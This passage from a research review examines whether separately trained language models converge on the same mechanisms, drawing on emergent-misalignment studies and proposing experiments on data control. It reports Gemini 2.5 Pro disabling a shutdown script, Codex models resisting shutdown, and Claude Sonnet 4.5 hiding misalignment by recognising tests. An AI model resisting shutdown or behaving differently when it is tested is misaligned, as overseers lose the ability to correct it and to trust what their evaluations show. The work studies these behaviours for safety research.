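All the fine-tuned models started from one checkpoint, so they shared everything learned in pretraining. Their apparent mechanism convergence therefore shows that different datasets can push one model the same way, but not that two pretraining runs would produce models with the same direction.

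The convergence also depends on the data. Li, Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with more datasets in two 32-billion-parameter models. In the Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Format alone made a large difference in the Qwen model, where the medical dataset and a version of it rewritten as code gave directions with a similarity of only 0.46.

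A shared direction could still come from different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 heads in each version by how far the head moved the original model's activity in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. If the rankings were random and independent, the expected number of such heads would be less than 0.001.

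Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers considerably:

| Fine-tuning data | Before replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The researchers also moved the output of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, this restored 59% to 119% of those heads' effect on which of two prepared answers the model favoured. The heads therefore seem to function similarly in all three models, though these tests used only nine prompts. The medical model kept more than half of its misalignment after replacement, so other parts must contribute. Because all three models started from the same weights, the heads could be in the same positions. The seed sweeps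 suggest this would be much less likely after separate pretraining.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that the weight changes from different harmful tasks were also similar, and that interpolating between two misaligned models produced models that were still harmful. The BERT runs, by contrast, fell into separate basins. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset, and none gave a clearly better-aligned model with similar or lower training loss. These results suggest that path dependence is low in this kind of short fine-tuning, where the starting model and the data seem to determine most of the outcome.

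### Evidence that the mechanism existed before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning selects an existing mechanism, as the selection view holds, researchers should be able to find that mechanism beforehand and control the outcome by blocking it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the responses were identical, any difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, lay in overlapping subspaces.

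Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on data that normally makes it misaligned, while removing this persona subspace from its activations throughout training. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona activations to the original model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is unusually direct evidence for selection, but it comes from one model. The same intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so some of the protection may come from blocking learning in general. The model had already been through post-training, so the subspace may not have formed during pretraining.

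Nadaf's finding that code shares the persona subspace seems to conflict with the near-zero similarity that Li, Dai and colleagues found between code and medical advice. This may be because Nadaf held the text constant, while a direction calculated from differing answers also picks up their style and content. Li, Dai and colleagues also object to the persona account because fine-tuning does not seem to switch the whole model to an evil persona. The further a question was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's representations, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Models only instructed to act evil showed no such pattern.

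In both findings, the original model still mattered a great deal, since its representations helped to predict where the misalignment would appear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning in reasoning models can also produce emergent misalignment, so the effect is not confined to supervised fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues found that aligned pretraining documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, so a good average score after post-training may offer little protection against later training on a narrow dataset.

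### What behavioural results leave open

The document experiments measure almost only behaviour. When a model's rate of misaligned choices falls from 45% to 9%, it may have acquired a general disposition that also applies in unfamiliar settings. It may instead have learned how AIs usually choose in a certain kind of scenario, or learned to prefer whichever option sounds more responsible. All three would produce similar scores on a two-option test, and the resulting behaviour would differ most in long tasks without labelled options.

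Tracing the mechanism could help distinguish these possibilities. Tice and colleagues' late-insertion models share a pretraining checkpoint with the ordinary model, so researchers could use Haseeb and Tahir's method of swapping the outputs of individual attention heads between models. If a few heads accounted for the improvement on the multiple-choice test, and the same heads mattered when the model acted as an agent, that would be evidence of a general disposition. If different heads mattered in each setting, the test score would be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

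It could also show whether later training removes a mechanism or only suppresses it. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of already misaligned models, and the tendency to misbehave remained after each one. After the most precise edit, almost all of the relevant activity re-formed inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. If bad behaviour disappears after post-training, a developer needs to know whether it could return just as easily. The same question applies to good behaviour in the wash-out test, where the model that lost 88% of its improvement may have kept the underlying mechanism and stopped using it.

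The most useful evidence for the comparison with seed sweeps would come from base models pretrained separately on the same data. If each model already contained a similar persona subspace, and the same fine-tuning selected it in each, the runs would converge. If the subspaces differed, identical post-training could select different mechanisms in different runs, even if it added no path dependence of its own.

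## Experiments that could settle control at scale

A frontier developer normally trains a model only once, so the cheapest evidence about control would come from a run that is already planned. Researchers could test many predictions on that run, but measuring how often a mechanism forms requires repeated runs, which they could afford for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters.

### What one run can show

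Suppose small-model experiments produce a theory about which data favour a mechanism, and a developer uses it to predict that a frontier model will learn that mechanism. Suppose also that the prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if the theory holds at this scale, and a 50% chance if small-model results do not carry over. One success then favours the theory by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence in it from 50% to 64%. A failure would be more informative, favouring the view that small-model results do not carry over by 5 to 1.

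If the developer registers ten such independent predictions before training, ten successes would favour the theory by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. Nine successes, about the number the theory predicts, would favour it by 40 to 1. Eight would favour it by only 4.4 to 1, and seven would favour the rival view by about 2 to 1.

The two views must disagree about how likely the predictions are to succeed. Nearly everyone expects a frontier model to form induction heads, so predicting them would not help decide between the views. If each prediction had an 85% chance under the rival view, ten successes would favour the theory by only 1.8 to 1, the same as the single success above.

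It is harder to make the ten predictions independent, because they share a seed, a dataset and a training history. One accident in training could spoil several at once, and some may depend on the same circuit. If the ten fall into three groups whose members always succeed or fail together, ten successes count as three and favour the theory by 5.8 to 1.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tested whether a single training run can include many experiments. They ran ten during the pretraining of models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, changing 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. Five of the ten repeated earlier studies on topics such as data poisoning and memorisation, and all five reproduced the original conclusions. The experiments did little harm to benchmark performance. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with them scored 55.2% on 10,000 held-out questions,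 compared with 55.5% for a similar model trained without them.

Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whether or not the others are present. To check this in advance, they took a saved checkpoint, trained it briefly on the data for one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of the others. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, though the test did not suit one of them. Benchmarks did interact, as when training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

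This check detects interference between interventions, but two outcomes could pass it and still tend to succeed in the same runs because they depend on the same chance events early in training. Detecting that correlation would require repeated runs.

A single run is also weak evidence of reliability. If a mechanism forms in the only run, the usual 95% lower confidence bound on how often it would form is just 5%. And without a comparison run on unchanged data, the developer does not know whether the mechanism would have formed anyway.

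### How many runs a comparison needs

Measuring control takes two groups of runs, or arms, one for each version of the data. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each arm:

n ≈ [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of runs that learn the mechanism in the two arms, and p̄ is their average. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a shift from 50% to 90%, n is 19.4, so each arm needs about 20 runs.

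The formula is unreliable for very small groups, but the extreme case is easy to count directly. Suppose none of four runs learns the mechanism on the original data and all four learn it on the altered data. If the data made no difference, a complete split in either direction would happen 2 times in 70, or 2.9% of the time. With three runs per arm the figure would be 10%, so each arm needs at least four.

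Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their 6.9-billion-weight models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a common data-centre chip. The table shows the computing time for four possible shifts, based on that figure.

| Change in the share of runs with the mechanism | Runs per arm | H100 hours for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| None to all | 4 | 160,000 |
| 50% to 90% | 20 | 800,000 |
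| 50% to 70% | 93 | 3.7 million |
| 5% to 1% | 285 | 11.4 million |

The 800,000 GPU-hours would take about a month on 1,000 GPUs and cost $1.6 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. The main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took more, roughly 960,000 GPU-hours. An organisation that can train one good open model could therefore run a well-powered test of control at 7 billion weights.

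The comparison in the last row matters most for safety and is the least affordable. A developer who has already reduced an unwanted mechanism to 5% of runs would need hundreds of runs to confirm that a further change had reduced it to 1%. Even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. Experiments of this size can show that control exists but not that it is reliable.

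Researchers can save money by starting with four runs per arm and continuing only if the result is unclear, as long as they fix the stopping rule in advance. They should also decide beforehand how to count runs that settle on neither rule, since some of the small grammar models never settled. Using the same seeds in both arms would probably save little, because small early differences are enough to make runs diverge.

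### A grid of seeds, data mixtures and sizes

In the most direct experiment, researchers would train models with many seeds on each of several data mixtures, at several model sizes. They would classify each finished model by its answers on an out-of-distribution test, then check the classification by intervening on the suspected circuit. If changing the mixture moved the share of runs that learned a given mechanism in the same direction at every size, and the shift did not shrink as models grew, that would be strong evidence for control at scale. A shift that shrank or reversed with size would count against it.

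The largest models would use most of the compute. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights, compute grows with the square of model size. If a 6.9B run takes 20,000 hours, a 2.2B run would take about 2,000 and a 690M run about 200. Running twenty seeds on each of two mixtures at all three sizes would then take 888,000 hours, 90% of them for the 6.9B models. Running only four seeds per mixture at 6.9B would reduce the total to 248,000 hours.

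That saving limits the experiment, because with four seeds we can detect only an all-or-nothing shift at the size that matters most. Training one model per size would be even worse. Zhao and colleagues showed that a single run at each size can suggest a sudden threshold when the odds are actually changing gradually.

Several open releases already contain part of such a grid. Until recently the best was the Pythia sweep by van der Wal and colleagues, who stopped at 410M because of the compute required. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) describes newer releases that go further.

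| Release | Model sizes | What varies between runs |
|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | Ten seeds per size, with 154 checkpoints per run |
| DataDecide | 7M to 1.3B | Three seeds per size, on different datasets |
| Marin Delphi | 447M to 9.7B | Three seeds at each of eleven sizes |
| Hubble | 1.2B to 8.3B | Near-copies whose training text differs by 0.02% to 0.08% |

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used these models to measure how much predictions vary between seeds. They combined the predictions of runs that differed only in seed and recorded how far the combined prediction's loss fell below the runs' average loss. This gap, which they call the spread, is zero if the runs make identical predictions. In the Delphi models, it roughly halved between 447M and 9.7B. Across the multi-seed families, a tenfold increase in size reduced it by 27% to 37%.

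This extends the earlier finding that next-token predictions become more alike with size, which covered models only up to 410M. But the models' avoidable error shrank faster than their disagreement, so disagreement grew from an estimated 9% of that error to 14% in Delphi. A larger model's remaining mistakes are therefore more likely to be specific to its training run. The models also disagreed more on specialised text, such as chess games and formal proofs, than on ordinary web text.

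None of this identifies mechanisms, and three seeds are too few to estimate how often one forms. A mechanism that appears in 20% of runs would be absent from all three about half the time. Still, an academic group could look for known circuits in the Delphi models without training anything. DataDecide varies both seed and data, so it would also allow a test of control up to 1.3B parameters. The test would be rough, because swapping whole datasets is a much blunter change than a targeted intervention.

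Only an organisation that trains models at this scale could add the missing seeds. The Marin project is well placed, since it has already trained the 33 Delphi models. Trott expects filling the gap to take coordination between institutions, partly because developers train models for commercial or specific research purposes. As a result, the available models are not a representative sample of the possible ones.

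### Planting two rival rules in realistic data

Natural text usually fits one rule better than another, so a realistic test of control needs researchers to create a case where two rules fit equally well. They could write a small artificial language whose examples fit both rules, using made-up words so that web text doesn't favour either one. They could then mix it into ordinary pretraining data and add material that indirectly favours one rule, as the copied statements did in the grammar experiments.

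Planting a rule requires little text. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced only 0.09% of their training data with synthetic reasoning problems and still saw a clear improvement on problems of that kind. The improvement appeared only in models with at least 546M parameters, so a planted rule has to be simple enough for the smallest model in the comparison to learn.

One run could hold many planted pairs, so researchers could make a proper comparison without a second run. They could plant ten unrelated pairs, choose five at random to receive material favouring the simpler rule, and give the other five material favouring the more complex one. The probability that the model would follow the favoured rule in all ten pairs by luck is 1 in 252. Shared accidents of training do not undermine this calculation, because the probability comes from the random choice of pairs. The calculation does assume that material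 for one pair does not affect another, which researchers could check with the checkpoint test described above.

Success would show that indirect data can determine which rule a model learns from a large, mixed dataset, at least for that seed. If the model followed the simpler rule in every pair regardless of the added material, that would be evidence against this kind of control. A few more runs with new seeds would show whether the result repeats.

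An artificial language may be unusually easy to control, which is a weakness of this test. The model could handle it with an isolated circuit that nothing else in the training data affects, whereas honesty probably draws on much of what a model learns. Planted pairs with ordinary words and everyday subjects would be more realistic, but web text might then break the tie. A developer of open models could include this test in a planned run, and a frontier developer could do so privately.

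The same setup could test control by feedback. In one of their experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk measured every 1,000 steps how well the model knew a set of invented facts, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in the coming data. The measure finished at 0.05 against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. A developer who adjusts the data this way does not need to know the right amount beforehand and can respond if a seed drifts from the target. But the method depends on the quality of the measurement, and a higher score does not guarantee that the intended mechanism produced it.

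### Branches from one checkpoint

Researchers can save most of the compute by sharing the early part of training. They would copy one pretrained checkpoint many times and put each copy through midtraining with a different seed and one of two datasets. Tice and colleagues built some of their models this way, with one run for each dataset. At their token counts, a midtraining branch takes about 1,800 H100 hours, so 40 branches would take about 73,000. With only a billion tokens of extra training per branch, all 40 would take roughly 1,500 hours in total.

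If the altered data changed the share of branches that ended up with a mechanism, a developer would know that late data can control that mechanism from that starting point. If every branch kept the mechanism it started with, the developer would have to intervene earlier or use more data.

However, branches vary much less than independent runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this in models of up to 170M that read text one byte at a time. If runs share a fraction s of their training, the share of the spread that they lose is approximately

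0.857 × s^0.445

Branching after only 2.5% of training loses about 17% of the spread, branching halfway through loses about 63%, and branching with 10% of the run left loses about 82%, though the last figure is an extrapolation. Branches that train only small add-on matrices, a low-compute method called LoRA, varied even less, by a further factor of two to four.

Forty branches that all agree may therefore have inherited their agreement from the checkpoint. Researchers could test this by branching from checkpoints of several runs with different seeds, such as the three Delphi runs at one size. If the same data moved the branches of all three, the result would not depend on one run's history.

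Branching at several points in training would also show when a rule becomes fixed. If branches from the 20% mark end up with a mixture of rules, while branches from the 60% mark all follow their parent's rule, then the rule probably became fixed between those points. An intervention would have to come before the 60% mark or be strong enough to reverse the rule. This experiment would directly measure path dependence, meaning how well a partly trained model predicts the finished one.

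Most university groups with access to a computing cluster could run short branches. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for continuing the pretraining of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models with modified data. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* covers midtraining runs that already vary in compute, data mixture and learning rate, but it forecasts loss on mathematical text, not mechanisms.

### Resetting part of a trained model

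Partial reinitialisation introduces randomness with even less compute. Researchers would reset a model's upper layers and retrain it on a chosen mixture, as Zhao and colleagues did with two Qwen models. They would then measure the share of resets that relearn each rule. If control holds, this share should change with the mixture, so a constant share would count against it.

The spread among resets may be too small, because they start with the same lower layers, or too large, because recovery from a reset may be erratic. To find out which error dominates, researchers could reset one of the ten Pythia 410M seeds many times and compare the resulting spread with the spread among the ten original runs. They could then reset the top layer, the top quarter and the top half in turn. If the share of runs following each rule hardly changed with the depth of the reset, the method would be more credible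 for larger models that nobody can retrain from scratch.

This design suits small groups, since each trial is a short training run on an existing model. They can quickly try many data mixtures and pick a few for a test that needs more compute. But the design can't settle whether independent pretraining runs would respond the same way, because all the resets start from the same pretrained model.

### Following one intervention to the end of post-training

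Control over a base model is of limited use if later training undoes it. Researchers could take four pretraining runs from each arm, give all eight the same fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and repeat the measurements after each stage. The reinforcement learning should reward something unrelated to the intervention, such as solving coding problems, so that it does not teach the desired behaviour again.

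The case for control would be strong if the arms still behaved differently at the end and the same circuit still accounted for the difference. If the arms ended up alike, or swapped places as happened with Tice and colleagues' misaligned documents, a developer could not rely on pretraining data alone. If the arms still behaved differently but a new circuit accounted for it, the result would be intermediate, since the data would have had a lasting effect through a mechanism nobody had planned.

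Repeating post-training with extra seeds takes little compute, but it cannot replace extra pretraining runs. Ten fine-tuned copies of one base model still come from a single pretraining run, so counting them as ten independent runs would overstate the certainty of the results.

The arms may also differ in general ability. Tice and colleagues found that models trained on aligned documents scored on average 2 to 4 points lower than their ordinary model across seven benchmarks. They ran only one seed per condition, so they could not tell how much of the gap was natural variation. A less capable model might choose differently in a test because it understands the scenario less well.

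As Tice and colleagues acknowledge, a 6.9B model cannot handle long tasks with tools, so it is poorly suited to studying the behaviours that matter most. They have released their models and data, so another group could add reinforcement learning without paying for pretraining. Only frontier developers and open developers with a full post-training pipeline, such as Ai2, could test capable agents.

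### Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

In the last design, researchers measure a mechanism in a series of small models, fit a trend, and publish a forecast for a larger model before training it. This design most closely matches what a frontier developer needs, and the same procedure has already been used to forecast loss. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin team published a forecast loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active at a time. The finished model's loss was lower than forecast, which is a good result for loss, but a forecast of a mechanism would have to treat an error in either direction as a miss.

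Guide Labs has come closest to doing this for internal structure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with an added module that routes its predictions through about 33,000 labelled concepts and a larger set of unlabelled ones that it learns on its own. The researchers trained small versions across three orders of magnitude of compute, fitted trends, and extrapolated to the 8-billion-weight model.

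The forecast of loss was fairly good. A formula with separate terms for model size and tokens predicted 2.61, and the model reached 2.72, a gap of 0.11 nats. A straight line on logarithmic axes, fitted to the same small models, predicted about 2.25, which was 0.47 too low, so the choice of formula mattered a great deal even for a quantity as regular as loss.

Madsen and colleagues also forecast four measures of interpretability, once from total compute alone and once from model size and token count separately. Both forecasts of the module's error in identifying concepts matched the actual value of 0.002 to three decimal places. The table gives the results for the other three measures.

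| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each prediction that comes through the concept module | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match between a concept's label and the words it favours (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The forecasts of overlap erred in opposite directions. The formula with separate terms fit the small models better, explaining 94% of the variation compared with 75% for compute alone, but its forecast was less accurate. The forecasts in the two more accurate rows were also easier to get right than they look, because both measures have a ceiling and the small-model trends were already levelling off towards it.

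The test of the overlap forecast was also confounded. Overlap rose sharply in the final third of pretraining, which had not happened in the 1-billion-weight trials. Guide Labs then added a midtraining stage, partly to fix this, and the actual figure comes from a model whose token count includes that stage. Comparing only the forecast and the final value would miss the earlier rise.

A second failure came from the training schedule. Steerling learns by filling in hidden words, and gradually hiding more of them had worked slightly better in small trials. In the full run, scores on two benchmarks began to fall once about half the words were hidden, and MMLU lost roughly a quarter of its peak score. Madsen and colleagues attribute the decline to the schedule. A data intervention that works on small models could fail in the same way if its side effects appear only in longer training.

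More seeds would not have prevented this kind of mistake. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 seeds of a 142,000-weight transformer to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each state, and a simple probe tested how accurately the transformer's activations encoded those probabilities. The probe's error fell smoothly over 10 million training steps, roughly as a power law. In one model trained for 100 million steps, the error stopped falling, then rose and began to level off.

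A possible explanation is that the network's internal state approaches a destination α that lies a short distance δ from the ideal encoding β. While the state is far from both, moving towards α also brings it closer to β, so the measured error falls like a power law. The state may then pass close to β on its way to α, after which the error rises and settles at δ². Farrugia-Roberts came up with this explanation after seeing the error start to rise, and correctly predicted that it would level off, but a simple version of the model did not match the measured curve in detail.

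The reversal comes from one run, so it may not happen in every seed, but it shows that a trend can be smooth within the measured range and fail beyond it. Sixteen seeds gave a precise estimate of what happens in 10 million steps but no evidence about the next 90 million. The reversal also suggests that forecasts of mechanisms can go wrong because researchers measure how closely a network matches the mechanism they have in mind, while the network may be converging on something slightly different.

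Forecasts therefore need wide margins. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, find that the standard confidence intervals on scaling trends are too narrow beyond the range of the data. Forecasting which of two rules a model will follow is even harder, because it depends on their relative strength. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* describes the same problem in multiple-choice tests, where a model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to the right answer and to each wrong one, so a forecaster has to predict them all. Similarly, small errors in forecasting the strength of each rule could reverse the prediction of which one the model will follow.

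It would be sensible to forecast the share of larger runs that will learn a mechanism under each data mixture, using about 20 seeds at each small model size to fit the forecast. Four larger runs per mixture could then refute a forecast that nearly all runs will switch mechanisms. They would only weakly test a forecast of 70%, because the only result that would clearly count against it is zero out of four, which has a 0.8% chance of happening if the forecast is right. A developer with only one large run would have to pool forecasts for many mechanisms and check whether about 70% of those given a 70% chance came true.

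Researchers can practise forecasting on existing models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) combines controlled training runs at 31M parameters with saved checkpoints from Pythia models of up to 6.9B and from OLMo 2 7B. A group could fit a forecast on its own small runs and publish it before examining the larger checkpoints, with almost no further training. Because those models' training data are fixed, this would only test forecasts of which mechanism forms. To test a forecast of how the mechanism responds to an intervention, a developer has to register the forecast, change the data and train the larger model.

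## How much research priority the question deserves

The practical importance of whether mechanisms converge, and whether data control them, depends on how much the answers would change what developers and safety researchers do. The table shows what would follow from each combination of answers for a given behaviour.

| | Data can change the mechanism | The mechanism forms whatever the data |
|---|---|---|
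| **Runs agree** | Shape the mechanism through the data, and reuse findings on models trained on similar data | Reuse findings widely, stop spending on data shaping, and look for other levers |
| **Runs disagree** | Use data to improve the odds, then check which mechanism the finished model has | Examine every model afresh |

The top left cell has a drawback. If the data determine the mechanism, developers can more easily shape the next model, but findings about one model carry over only to models trained on similar data. Developers usually change their data between generations, so studying the last model may reveal less about the next.

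It makes sense to require stronger evidence for convergence than against it, because wrongly assuming convergence is the more harmful mistake. A developer who makes it might release a model based on checks made on its predecessor, whereas wrongly assuming that runs learn different mechanisms only wastes effort on examining each model from scratch.

If changing the data made no difference, developers would need another way to influence what a model learns. Researchers at Google DeepMind describe a method, also used in Nadaf's persona experiment, that removes the internal activity associated with an unwanted concept during fine-tuning. The researchers expect strong enough training pressure to defeat any such method, and are most hopeful about nudging a model from one solution to another. That might suit rules that fit the data equally well, since training would then put little pressure on the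 model to switch back.

Some decisions hardly depend on whether small-model evidence transfers in general. A developer can add a few million tokens of documents late in training, as Anthropic did, and measure the result without a theory of control. The question matters more when the intervention has to come early in an expensive run, or when nobody can measure whether it worked.

### The case for high priority

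Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development to industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get a specified product. AI developers can similarly predict a model's loss, but many different solutions reach the same loss, and developers can't predict which one training will produce. Models that pass the same tests can still behave differently elsewhere, so the researchers conclude that alignment requires understanding how data shape a model's internal structure.

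Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also answer people who think trial and error will be enough. They expect advanced AI to push the world far outside familiar conditions, and they compare this to the history of steam engines. Engineers improved early engines largely by tinkering, but as they raised the pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations in Britain and France. Making the engines safe then required thermodynamics.

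The comparison with thermodynamics is a good argument for having a theory eventually, but a weaker one for investing in the theories now available. Thermodynamics applies to both small and large engines, while researchers dispute whether the theory of small networks applies to large ones. The argument is also more about control than convergence, because someone who trains a single model mainly needs to know how data will shape that run. Agreement between runs matters to them indirectly, since it determines how much they can learn from experiments on other runs.

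Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that understanding is also valuable because it should last longer. If nobody knows why a fix works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. Gao expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, so knowledge that applies only to current models will lose its value.

Gao also defends work on small models as a step towards larger ones, arguing that a fully understood model the size of GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to build an understandable GPT-2. This assumes that mechanisms recur from one size to the next. The work on addition and verb agreement supports that assumption. Induction heads give a reason for caution, because larger models have them but rely more on other heads for some tasks.

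Small-model findings have had some practical use. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. This is a gain in capability, however, and doesn't show that such findings can make models safer.

### The case for lower priority

Neel Nanda helped establish the study of toy networks by reverse-engineering the clock algorithm, and now leads a team that has moved away from that kind of work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, explains that the team was disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering. It now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

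The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with being tested, and subtracted it. The rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had only a very incomplete understanding of the model. (The direction might also have carried some concept related to misalignment, which would inflate the 8%, but Google DeepMind thinks this unlikely.)

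A second example needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction to prioritise. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

These examples suggest that researchers can often improve or explain behaviour without knowing how the mechanism formed. They also make convergence less important, because only the procedure for deriving a direction has to transfer between models. Researchers can repeat it on each model, even if the resulting directions have nothing in common.

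The team advises that any method using a model's internals should have to compete with simply getting better data, which it calls an extremely strong baseline. Developers can improve data by trial and error, without a theory of which mechanism forms.

The team is also wary of most of the models on which the convergence evidence rests. It holds projects on toy models and tiny language models, including GPT-2 small, to a higher standard because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. The team studied sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 and improved their scores for reconstructing a model's activity, but it could not tell what a given score meant for any practical use. Measures of similarity between seeds have the same problem. For example, nobody knows how similar two runs' attention heads would have to be to justify skipping an inspection.

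This position still allows some small-model work. A proxy task can be as simple as a falsifiable prediction, so a small-model study that correctly predicted which rule a larger model would learn should count as meeting one. Google DeepMind agrees that part of the field should do curiosity-driven basic science, but claims that the next researcher to choose a topic should probably do something more practical.

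Critics doubt that researchers can make that choice well. One commenter on the post argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, even if it produced no understanding.

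These objections are a reason to fund a variety of approaches, but not to favour the convergence question over other basic science. A better reason to prioritise it is that clear experiments can address it and their results would change decisions.

### When testing and inspection are not enough

If a developer runs a million test conversations and finds no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion real conversations. Even this bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If two rules give the same answer to every test question, another million questions of the same kind won't show which one the model learned.

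Trial and error therefore works well for frequent, visible failures and badly for rare ones or for situations that do not yet exist. It also fails if the model can recognise a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Inspecting the model's internals made that evaluation usable, so the example is equally evidence against relying on behaviour alone and against needing a theory.

Inspection has limits too. Google DeepMind considers interpretability good at qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it aims to find evidence about why a model took a particular harmful action rather than to prove that a model is aligned. This makes inspection better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Developers also can't inspect a finished model until they have paid for the training run.

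Fixes found by trial and error may not transfer either. In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the clarification that had worked on Gemini. The pragmatic approach relies on current models being good proxies for future ones, so it still depends partly on what carries over from one model to another.

### When small-scale theory is not enough

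The argument for theory is weakest where its predictions have already failed to extrapolate, as with the failed complexity prediction in the bracket task and the reversed trend in Farrugia-Roberts's small transformer. A developer who relied on such a prediction without checking it in a larger run could do worse than one who tried several datasets.

Theory would be most useful for inputs that nobody can test, but nobody can check its predictions there. The best workaround is to try it first on cases where researchers can check the answer, such as the planted rules described earlier. If it can't predict those outcomes in a large model, there is little reason to rely on its predictions about honesty.

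A complete theory of control would also leave open the important question of what behaviour to aim for. *Sequent*, the announcement that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Timaeus were joining forces, makes this point about singular learning theory, Timaeus's main research focus. The theory might identify when to intervene in training without settling that question. The announcement proposes scalable oversight as part of the answer, meaning methods that help people judge work too difficult for them to assess unaided.

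### What funders and institutes have prioritised

No major funder appears to have ranked this exact question, but several have ranked or funded broader topics that include it. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to 21 areas of technical safety research, marks its favourite areas with a star and those with a higher bar for funding with a dagger. It gives neither mark to the two areas closest to this question, which are toy models for interpretability and the theory of inductive biases (a network's tendency to learn some solutions rather than others). Starred areas include jailbreaks, hidden backdoors, and safeguards against models that try to sabotage their developers.

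The guide's reasoning is close to the argument above. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) preferred experiments on today's language models wherever they could answer the question. It wanted theory for questions that experiments alone can't answer, such as those that require searching every possible input, and expected theory to become more necessary as AI advances. Its suggested projects included studying how real deep learning departs from singular learning theory and relating the biases of post-training to those of pretraining. It also recommended two grants to Timaeus, totalling $1,557,000 (Good Ventures, *Timaeus*, 2025).

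AISI has come closest to asking the question directly. Its *Learning Theory* notes that training runs with identical architectures can reach qualitatively different solutions, and asks which training conditions reliably select each one, whether developers could monitor this at scale, and how much generalisation depends on random initial weights. The agenda is part of The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million that deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated, so the agenda's inclusion suggests that AISI considers the topic neglected as well as important. AISI lists learning theory among the fields of the 60 funded projects, but *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

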